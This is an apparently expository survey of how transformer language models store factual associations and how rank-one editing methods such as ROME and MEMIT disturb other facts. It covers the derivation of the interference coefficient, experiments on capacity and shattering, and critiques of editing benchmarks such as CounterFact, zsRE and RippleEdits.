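*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that linear maps reproduced a model's answers more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations it tested. Some relations seemed to need a non-linear step.

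In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for one relation to the subjects of another. Several maps still gave the right object more than 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with a subject, whether the subject is a capital city or a dish. A successful probe for someone's country of birth may therefore detect only a general link to that country. If so, a real model's vectors lack the separate block for each relation that the construction's vectors have.

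### Exponential capacity and the linear law

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported that capacity grows exponentially with model width, which seems to contradict the roughly constant number of bits per parameter in earlier measurements. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts with three relations and gave every entity its own token. For each dataset, they looked for the smallest width at which the model learned every fact, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact and an extensive search over training settings. From 45 to 49,920 facts, the minimum width followed

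d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

where N is now the number of facts. In the upper part of this range, doubling the number of facts adds only about 2 to the width. Statistical tests rejected a power law, though only once the data included the larger datasets. The result also depended on careful training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the minimum width grew much faster, roughly as N^0.75.

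The largest dataset had 16,640 entities and 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and a model of width 19 learned all of it. Outside the embedding table, that model has only 4,617 parameters. Even at 32 bits each, they could hold less than 150,000 bits, so they cannot contain all the facts. The embedding table has about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total, compared with 25% in the smallest model.

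The width grows slowly because each embedding only has to hold the facts about one entity. Each entity has three facts, and each fact takes log₂ 16,640, or about 14 bits. That makes 42 bits for an embedding of 19 numbers, or about 2.2 bits per number. When the number of entities doubles, each fact takes one more bit, so each embedding has to hold only three more bits. But the number of embeddings also doubles, so capacity is exponential in the width and still roughly linear in the total number of parameters.

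Basareh and colleagues' own totals are consistent with this. Their models stored 0.72 to 1.80 bits per parameter, counting every parameter, on datasets of up to 780 facts, then levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 on datasets of 1,560 facts or more. This plateau is close to the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured with biographies, although the two studies used different data, vocabularies and amounts of training.

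Facts can also be stored outside the embedding table. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied how many entities shared them. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45. By the same method of counting, the first model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter, with 99% of its parameters in the embedding table, and the second stores about 1.8, with only about a quarter of its parameters there. When the table is small, other weights have to hold most of the facts, and they seem to store a similar number of bits per parameter.

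The results for depth are similar. At a fixed width of 8, going from one layer to 16 raised capacity from 730 to 4,850 facts. Capacity grew less than proportionally to depth, but so did the embedding table, and the models stored between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth tested.

### Names that span several tokens

Ordinary language models split most names into several tokens. The Space Needle has no embedding row of its own, and the row for "Needle" is shared with every other phrase that contains the word. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the effect of this in small transformers trained on sentences about real entities. When each word was a token, linear probes recovered the right answer from the embeddings 71% of the time, compared with over 97% in a similar experiment where every entity had its own token.

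In a model with many layers, the vector at the last token of a name could replace the missing row. Early feed-forward layers would add the subject's attributes to this vector, and later layers would select one. This fits both the enrichment that *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* found and the version of the theorem in which attention does the selecting. The same study gave the later attention layers of GPT-2 XL the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment was complete. This cut the rate at which those attention layers extracted the answer by up to half.

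However, the last token of an entity's name may not fully substitute for a row of the entity's own. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that the last token's vector does not generally encode all the tokens of the name.

If this combined account is right, later feed-forward layers act as selectors, while early ones still work as an associative memory from names to attributes. The facts would then take up feed-forward weights, and a model couldn't store them in fewer weights just because selection needs few.

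Some new models do give longer names their own rows. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a set of large tables that a model consults using the last few tokens of text. A gate multiplies what the model retrieves by a number that depends on the context. Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary models waste early layers rebuilding such entries by computation. With the total parameter count fixed, their models predicted text best when the tables held about 20 to 25% of the parameters not active for each token and experts held the rest.

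Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, tested how much DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model with such tables, relies on them. Setting the tables to zero, which make up 40% of the stored model, reduced accuracy on questions about obscure entities from 52.4% to 15.6%, though the wrong answers were still well formed. In a question about the author of the novel *The Pianoplayers*, the gate was between 0.20 and 0.26 on the tokens of "Pianoplayers" but only 0.035 on "The". As in other removal experiments, the drop in accuracy may overstate how many facts the tables hold, but it shows that a large model built with lookup tables can come to depend on them for rare facts.

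Storing facts in embeddings could also affect editing. In the idealised construction, changing France's capital means rewriting one block of one row, which doesn't affect other subjects' facts, but changing the selector can affect them all. Trained embeddings are less neatly separated, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that dependencies between them may limit editing and unlearning, though they did not test this.

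## Why changing one fact moves others

To change a single fact in a trained model, researchers usually edit the weights of a feed-forward layer and leave the embeddings alone. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) by Meng and colleagues, edits W_out in one middle layer. Because all the facts in that layer share this matrix, editing one fact also changes what the layer returns for other facts, and a short formula gives the size of each change.

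### The three steps of an edit

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. We first need the key, which is the layer's list of activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several texts. Meng and colleagues had the model generate 20 short random texts and put each one before the name. Using the name alone lowered the overall score of their editing method, ROME, from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100 in their tests.

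Next we need the value, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer returns it. ROME replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent for at most 20 steps, keeping the model's weights fixed. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The penalty does not always work. After an edit to make GPT-2 XL name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

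The last step changes the matrix so that it returns the new value v for the key k. Write W for W_out, and treat it as an associative memory whose stored keys are the columns of a matrix K and whose values are the columns of V. The W with the smallest total squared error over the stored pairs satisfies

W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ = k_1 k_1ᵀ + k_2 k_2ᵀ + …

ROME looks for the matrix W_new that keeps this total error as small as possible while returning exactly v for k. In the standard method for such problems, the extra requirement adds one term to the equation, with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

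W_new C = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W_new − W) C = Λ kᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C then gives the update:

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k)ᵀ.

To find Λ, we apply both sides to k and require the result to be v:

Λ = (v − W k) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k).

The numerator, δ = v − W k, is the change the edit makes to the layer's output for the edited fact.

The derivation assumes that W was already the best least-squares memory, which nobody has shown for a trained language model. The result does not depend on this assumption. Of all the changes to W that make k return v, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the keys in C, whatever the starting W.

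C is the matrix Σ from Garcia and colleagues' theorem, multiplied by the number of stored keys. Multiplying k by the inverse of C turns it away from directions that many of the stored keys share, so the edit disturbs those keys less. If C were the identity matrix, ROME would add a multiple of the outer product δ kᵀ, as a plain outer-product memory does.

Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys recorded while GPT-2 XL processed Wikipedia articles. They sampled keys from all tokens, including words such as "the", not just subject names.

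### How far the other facts move

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this update does to every other key. If we edit fact i, the layer's output for fact j changes by

W_new k_j − W k_j = p(i,j) δ, where p(i,j) = k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_j / (k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_i).

All the outputs therefore move along the same line as the edited one, each by its own fraction of the change. The fraction is 1 for the edited fact. Its numerator is the kernel from the theorem by Garcia and colleagues, up to a constant that cancels, so the same similarity describes both how a layer responds to a query and how an edit spreads.

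If two stored facts have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), then C is the identity matrix and p is zero, so editing one fact leaves the other unchanged.

Editing one fact can leave another unchanged even if their keys are not at right angles. The earlier example used (1, 0) for the capital of France and (0.6, 0.8) for the capital of Japan, which have a dot product of 0.6. With only these two facts stored, C⁻¹k for France is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with Japan's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so we can edit France without moving Japan. In general, facts do not interfere if C is computed from exactly their keys and no key is a linear combination of the others.

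Now return to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and add a third fact with the key (1, 1)/√2. Two dimensions cannot hold three independent keys. C now has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and its inverse has the rows (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). If we edit the first fact, then

C⁻¹ k_1 = (0.75, −0.25).

The dot products of this vector with the three keys are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.35. Dividing each by 0.75 gives p = 1 for the edited fact, −1/3 for the second and 0.47 for the third.

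The edit moves the second fact, even though its key is at right angles to the edited one, because this reduces the shift in the third. Leaving the second fact alone would shift the third by 0.71 of the change, for a total squared shift of 0.50. Moving both lowers the total to 0.33, the minimum for any edit that returns v for k_1.

The effect also depends on which fact we edit. Editing the third fact moves the first by 0.71 of the change, while editing the first moves the third by only 0.47.

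Facts about the same subject are the extreme case. Because ROME's key identifies only the subject, p is close to 1 for any two questions about the Space Needle. The matrix cannot keep the tower's height separate from its location; only the choice of v can. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports on repeated edits with ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. When either method made several edits about one subject, the later edits disturbed the earlier ones.

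### How much real keys overlap

Hu and colleagues measured these coefficients in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B, using 128 facts that every model answered correctly. They recorded the key for each fact at the last token of the subject's name. With C estimated from Wikipedia, they calculated p in each layer for all 16,256 ordered pairs of different facts.

Every layer of every model had nonzero coefficients. Most were very small, with positive and negative values roughly balanced, and a few were large. Hu and colleagues measured the kurtosis of these values, which is high when most lie close to the average and a few lie far away. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, so they concluded that larger models keep facts more separate. It was lower in later layers than in early ones, and lower in Llama 2 than in much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia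 models.

Kurtosis is a poor measure of interference, however, because it describes only the shape of the distribution. If every coefficient doubled, every edit would disturb the other facts twice as much, but the kurtosis would stay the same.

The largest coefficients in the first layer are easier to interpret. In GPT-2 Small, the top 20 range from 1.00 down to 0.61. In GPT-J, 14 of the top 20 are 1.00 and the next is 0.13. GPT-J, the larger model, confuses fewer pairs in this layer, but it does not separate those pairs at all. Hu and colleagues give the example of two Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit in this layer that changed one writer's native language to French would also change the other's.

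They attribute such pairs to closely related knowledge, but spelling looks like a better explanation. The list for GPT-J also contains "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1", which come from rival companies, and the French names Trabaud and Rambaud. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward layer of each block in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives no information from earlier tokens. If two names end in the same token, their keys in that layer are identical and p must be 1. In GPT-2, attention comes first and adds some context, which is consistent with the slightly lower coefficients of 0.90 to 0.97 for the same two French names. ROME normally edits a middle layer, where the vector at the last token contains more information about the rest of the name, so these cases are weak evidence about ordinary edits.

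A shortage of dimensions does not by itself explain the interference among these 128 facts either. Even GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons per layer, so 128 different keys would almost always be linearly independent. An editor that calculated C from those keys alone could change any one of the facts and leave the other 127 untouched, but nothing would protect the rest of the model's text. (C would then have no ordinary inverse, but a generalised inverse would work in its place.) When C is calculated from Wikipedia, the edit is designed to limit disturbance to everything the layer processes, and the 128 facts get only a small share of that protection.

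This compromise matters because the keys of names differ from those of other text. In *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured the angles between keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. The keys of randomly chosen tokens were relatively close to perpendicular, while those of subject tokens overlapped significantly more. A matrix C computed mostly from ordinary tokens therefore probably gives too little weight to the directions that names share. With the keys for France and Japan, for example, if the sampled keys pointed equally often in every direction, C would be a multiple of the identity, and editing the fact about France would move the one about Japan by 0.6 times as much, instead of zero.

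### From a shifted output to a wrong answer

Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason models break down after many edits. Their formula is exact for the edited layer, so if every coefficient in it were zero, an edit would not change any of that layer's other outputs. But a changed output does not necessarily produce a wrong answer, and they leave out much of how one leads to the other.

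A fact survives a shift that is smaller than its margin. If we ignore the later layers, the margin of the correct object a over a competitor c changes as follows:

new margin = old margin − p(i,j) (v_c − v_a) · δ.

Suppose we replace Paris with Lyon in the three-key example, and that their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Suppose also that Paris is the answer to the third fact, where it scores 1 and Lyon scores 0. The edit adds 0.47 × (Lyon − Paris) to the third fact's output. Paris's score falls to 0.53 and Lyon's rises to 0.47, so the answer is still right, but the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.06. If Paris is also the answer to the second fact, the edit widens that fact's margin, because the coefficient there is −1/3, which raises Paris's score and lowers Lyon's.

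Since δ mostly exchanges the old object for the new one, the facts most at risk are those that share the old object and have a similar key. Meng and colleagues tested such facts, for instance the locations of other places in Paris after an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location. In GPT-2 XL, the share for which the model gave the old object a higher probability than the new one fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. One edit therefore does limited harm even to the facts we would expect it to disturb most.

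In GPT-2 XL, the roughly 30 blocks after the one that ROME edits are nonlinear, so they can shrink or magnify a shift. They can also cause side effects unrelated to overlapping keys. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT work by making later attention layers attend too strongly to the edited subject, and that the old fact stays in the model. A single sparse mask, which disables a small part of the network, undid more than 80% of the edits used to train it and 70% of others. After an edit to the Space Needle, excessive attention to it could distort an answer about another building when the prompt mentions both, even if their keys are well separated.

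Hu and colleagues also state that interference accumulates linearly over a series of edits. After n edits, the total shift of fact j is

p(1,j) δ_1 + p(2,j) δ_2 + … + p(n,j) δ_n.

This sum grows in proportion to n only if the terms tend to point in the same direction. The measured coefficients are centred on zero, and edits to unrelated facts have unrelated δ, so the sum grows only as √n, as with crosstalk between random facts. If coefficients are typically 0.01, 10,000 edits would move a fact about as far as one full edit. Linear growth would move it 100 times as far. A single coefficient close to 1 also moves a fact about as far as one full edit, so the few large coefficients may matter more than the many small ones. Shifts can still add up when edits are similar, for example when someone gives many similar subjects the same new object.

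To support their conclusion, Hu and colleagues repeatedly applied ROME to GPT-J and found that its confidence in unrelated facts fell until it could no longer recall them. This confirms that repeated edits do damage, which later work has studied in detail, but superposition is only one possible cause. A better test of superposition would check whether the facts with the largest coefficients are lost first.

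### Overlap or the number of new facts

The closest thing to such a test uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of ROME. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which countries various invented places are in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts with both kinds of name. Kaplan and colleagues then tested it on real places that were not in the fine-tuning data and whose countries it had known beforehand.

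Fine-tuning the model on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on the real places by 39 percentage points. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. For 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the similarity between the model's vectors for each kind of name and its vectors for real cities, where 1 means the same direction.

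| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two identifier pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One identifier piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented ones or with identifiers, a million facts with name-like subjects still caused a loss of 38 to 41 points, and a million facts with random identifiers as subjects still caused a loss of about 4.

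Most of this disturbance seems to happen in the feed-forward layers. In another experiment, the model learned new facts about real entities. Training only its feed-forward layers left it with 78.2% accuracy on facts outside the training data, almost the same as the 78.0% after training all its weights. Training only attention left accuracy at 93.1%, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts.

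Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with an outer-product memory. A training step on a new fact moves an old fact in proportion to the overlap ρ between the two keys, much as an edit does. After n new facts, the typical random shift of an old fact is at most proportional to

η √(S/d), where S = ρ_1² + ρ_2² + … + ρ_n²

and η is the learning rate. The chance of forgetting the old fact depends on its margin divided by this shift. The shift grows as √n if the average squared overlap stays the same, and in direct proportion to the overlap. Their derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer. The experiments broke this assumption, because many invented places shared a country, and Kaplan and colleagues use the model only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

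Their account also fits the results of trying to reduce the forgetting. Penalising changes to the weights barely helped unless the penalty was so strong that the model failed to learn the new facts. Penalising changes in the model's predictions reduced the forgetting from about 15 points to 2 in the experiment with real entities, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Two equally large changes to a matrix can differ greatly in how much they alter the scores of competing answers, but a limit on the size of the change restricts both equally.

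These experiments are better evidence for the role of overlap than the measurements by Hu and colleagues, because they tested how varying the overlap affected the damage. They do not settle what happens in a ROME edit, because fine-tuning changes many layers and can change the keys themselves. The random identifiers also all began with "Loc_", which may have helped the model treat them as a separate category. And a million such facts probably fill only a small part of the capacity of a model this size, so the experiment does not show how a nearly full memory would behave.

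### When an edit distorts a whole structure

So far we have treated the other facts as separate pairs of keys and values, but many facts depend on each other. If August comes after July, then July comes before August, and September is two months after July. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied what an edit does to related facts like these.

Nishi and colleagues arranged 2,048 invented entities in three rings, each in a different random order. In each ring, eight relations linked an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction, as in "the entity two steps clockwise from number 17". They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these links. Before any edit, the model recalled 94 to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It did almost as well on facts it had never seen and had to infer from the reverse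 relation. When they reduced the model's internal vectors to three dimensions, the entities lay along a ring in the right order.

Then they used ROME to change one fact at a time, replacing the correct neighbour with an entity one to four steps away from it.

| Distance between old and new answer | Recall lost on the edited ring | Recall lost on the other two rings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.5 points | 1.8 to 1.9 points |
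| 2 steps | 67 points | 67 points |
| 3 steps | 77 points | 75 to 76 points |
| 4 steps | 78 points | 75 to 78 points |

A single edit could therefore make the model lose most of the facts it knew, including facts about rings the edit did not involve. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average.

The ring of vectors broke up at the same time, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They measure it by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit, with zero meaning that no distance changed. The measure rose from 1.8 for one-step edits to about 28 for four-step edits. Across edits that corrected mistakes, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. However, one large shift could have produced both the shattering and the lost accuracy, so this correlation does not establish that the broken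 ring caused the wrong answers.

The formula for p helps explain why distance matters. The key depends on the entity we edit and not on the new answer, so every coefficient p(i,j) is the same for a one-step edit as for a four-step edit of the same fact. But an answer further round the ring needs a larger δ, which each coefficient multiplies. Overlap between keys therefore determines which facts an edit reaches, but the damage also depends on how far the new value is from the old one. We would expect the sudden jump from under 2 points to 67 if the shift exceeded the margins of many facts at about the same size, although Nishi and colleagues did not measure margins.

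The damage was probably so large largely because the model was small. Its vectors had only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so the keys had to overlap heavily. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 dimensions, and single edits to it don't cause comparable damage.

Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the twelve months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The ring stayed fairly intact when the false answers were one month off. It became more distorted when they were two or three months off, and the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning also fell gradually. The pattern matches that of the small model, but here the researchers made a series of edits to closely related facts. Each month was the subject of three edits with different answers, and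 those edits probably had to share one key.

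## How interference is measured

Suppose someone edits a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should now answer that the tower is in Italy, but its answers about the tower's height and the location of the Louvre should stay the same. Other answers are disputed, such as where the 1889 World's Fair took place. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for that fair, which was held in Paris. If the tower has always stood in Rome, perhaps the fair took place there too, but if someone moved it last year, the fair was still in Paris.

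Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects, while interference covers changes that should not have happened. Measuring either requires deciding which answers the edit should change, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often impossible. An edit comes without a source or context, and many edits are consistent with several possible worlds. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be no single right answer to where they live instead. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

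Tests of editing on ordinary models mostly use cases where the right answer is clear, because the correct probabilities after an edit aren't known. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on generated sentences with known statistical links, for example between where people studied and what work they do. They could then calculate the correct probability of each answer after an edit, and the edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

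### The standard scores

The best-known test set is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to evaluate ROME. It has 21,919 records, each with one false statement to insert, two rewordings of it and ten prompts about nearby subjects. Nearby subjects share the edited fact's relation and old object, as the Louvre does with the Eiffel Tower. CounterFact has three main scores:

- Efficacy (E) is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.
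- Paraphrase generalisation (P) is the same share for the reworded prompts.
- Specificity (N), also called locality or the neighbourhood score, is the share of prompts about nearby subjects for which the old object is still more probable than the new one.

The overall score is their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N).

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the scores were 100, 96.4 and 75.4, with a harmonic mean of 89.2. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J scored 100, 96.6 and 10.3. The plain average of these scores is 69.0, but their harmonic mean is 25.5, because one very low score pulls it down sharply. In our example, such a model would also give Rome as the location of most places in Paris.

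The neighbourhood score compares the probabilities of only two objects. If the edited model gives London a probability of 60% as the location of the Louvre, Paris 30% and Rome 5%, the Louvre still counts as undisturbed because Paris is more probable than Rome.

The neighbourhood score also doesn't measure how much the probabilities have moved. In GPT-J, ROME lowered the score only from 83.0 to 78.9, but the average gap between the probabilities of the old and new objects shrank from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points, a drop of more than a quarter. Some of the facts that still pass may therefore be easier for the next edit to overturn.

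Ten prompts are also a small sample. Suppose an edit ruins one fact in a thousand. In a model with a million facts, it would ruin a thousand, but ten randomly chosen prompts would include one of them only about 1% of the time. The average score over many edits would barely change. The prompts test nearby subjects, which are more at risk than random ones, but these subjects all share one relation and one old object.

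An older question-and-answer test set, zsRE, pairs each edit with one reworded question and one unrelated question, and the model has to rank the correct answer first. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but on CounterFact the same method cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 40.4. Meng and colleagues concluded that specificity on zsRE is not a sensitive measure of damage.

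### Supplying the correct answer during the test

Many editing studies use a procedure called teacher forcing to score answers longer than one token. At each position, the test software gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and checks only the next token. Suppose the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would begin with "Illinois". The software marks that word wrong but then supplies "Massachusetts", from which the model easily predicts "Institute", "of" and "Technology". If each word is one token, the model scores 75%, even though it would have named the wrong university on its own.

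Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much such practices inflate editing scores. They collected 19,249 questions from three common question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the answers that Llama 2 7B got wrong. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual editing tests but averaged 38.5% under ordinary question-answering conditions, where ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

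They then changed the test conditions one at a time on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The WISE method stores edits in an added memory module.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
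| Another language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Answer no longer cut off at the correct length | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

Teacher forcing inflates the scores, but cutting off the answer inflates them more. Without task instructions, ROME's score fell by 1.8 points when the model had to continue from its own words instead of the correct ones, and by 47.6 points when the software no longer cut off its answers. Many edited models gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. The edit may not have caused all of this, since an unedited model can also run on after a correct answer.

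Teacher forcing can also hide interference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to check for side effects. The model's own answers matched the dataset's on only 33% of them. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. Because the score hardly depends on whether the model can answer the question, it is a poor measure of whether an edit has removed that ability.

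### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, instead of comparing its answers with a dataset. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the probability of each possible next token before the edit and Q its probability afterwards, then

KL = sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all tokens.

Suppose the model gave Paris, Lyon and Berlin probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% before the edit, and 50%, 40% and 10% after it. The divergence is

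0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.4) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.19.

Paris still ranks first, so accuracy has not changed, but its lead over Lyon has shrunk from 65 points to 10. The share of prompts whose most probable next token stays the same is an easier measure to read.

To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits at once in Llama 3 8B. They varied the weight λ that MEMIT gives to protecting other keys.

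| Protection of other keys | Neighbourhood score | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 100 times the usual λ | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| Usual λ | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| One-hundredth of the usual λ | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

Edits made with the usual settings changed the top token for almost a quarter of the prompts, but the neighbourhood score barely changed. On zsRE, the teacher-forced score for unrelated facts rose from 38.5% to 43.4% after the edits, although only 43.6% of the top tokens stayed the same. The score may have risen because the edits taught the model to answer in the dataset's format.

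These measures can overstate damage for the same reason. They use only the first token after the question, so a model that now begins its answer with "Paris" instead of "The" counts as changed. They also cannot distinguish interference from wanted ripple effects, so researchers still have to choose prompts whose answers should stay the same.

### Testing what should follow from an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test set with six criteria. We can apply five of them to the Eiffel Tower.

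| Criterion | Question | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which country is the tower in? | Changes to Italy |
| Compositionality I | Who is the mayor of the city where it stands? | Changes to Rome's mayor |
| Compositionality II | In which city is Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower? | Changes to Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Changes to Rome |
| Relation specificity | How tall is the tower? | Stays the same |

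The sixth criterion, preservation, applies to relations with several correct objects. For example, adding a new sibling for the musician Prince should not remove his sister Tyka Nelson from the model's answers.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions for which the model could recall the relevant facts before the edit. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. But after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model passed only 26.5% of the logical generalisation tests and about 38% of the tests for each kind of composition. On relation specificity, where nothing should have changed, it was right only 37.6% of the time. We would expect such severe interference among facts about one subject when they share almost the same key. CounterFact's neighbourhood score doesn't detect this interference because all its prompts are about other subjects.

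Not all of these failures come from damaged weights, however. Cohen and colleagues also tested models by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. With randomly chosen facts, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters got 69.6% on relation specificity this way, compared with 38.9% after a ROME edit. In most of its failures across all the criteria, the model refused to answer, perhaps because the premise was invented.

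RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues note that it would not detect whether editing the capital of France in a model also changed the model's answer for the population of Poland.

Multi-hop questions test whether a model can use an edited fact as one step in a chain of reasoning, for example to name the river that runs through the Eiffel Tower's new city. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* on Qwen3-32B, an open model that can write out its reasoning before answering. They used three editing methods to insert false facts from MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. One of these methods, AlphaEdit, is a later relative of MEMIT that tries to restrict changes to directions that other keys do not use.

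| Method | Edited fact, no reasoning | Multi-hop, no reasoning | Edited fact, with reasoning | Multi-hop, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78.0% | 11.7% | 24.7% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 28.9% | 11.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6% | 17.6% | 35.5% | 14.2% |

Reasoning made the model worse even at recalling the edited fact. Gao and colleagues found examples in which a model recalled a new fact, generated reasoning that described it as fictional, and reverted to the old fact, so the old fact must still have been available. They got much better results by writing a background story for each new fact and training the model on multi-hop questions that required that fact. With reasoning, that model answered 83.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

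Reasoning can also make interference look smaller. In a set of more realistic updates, such as new company heads, the unedited model answered 97.0% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly. After ROME edits, the edited model answered 76.3% correctly without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model could still recover some of the knowledge that seemed lost by reasoning.

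### Tests of general ability

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each token, so lower is better. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens.

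Perplexity on unrelated text can reveal broad damage, but losing a single fact barely changes it. Suppose a 1,000-token text contains one fact, and an edit lowers the probability of the fact's object from 90% to 1%. The average negative log-probability rises by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045, so perplexity rises by less than 0.5%.

Researchers also test edited models on general tasks. Yang and colleagues cite three studies, including *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024), which found that editing can seriously impair performance on them. But a good result does not rule out interference. Gao and colleagues found that their own training method caused no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, although on the MQuAKE edits it lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 96.5% to between 83% and 92%, depending on the version and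 on whether the model reasoned.

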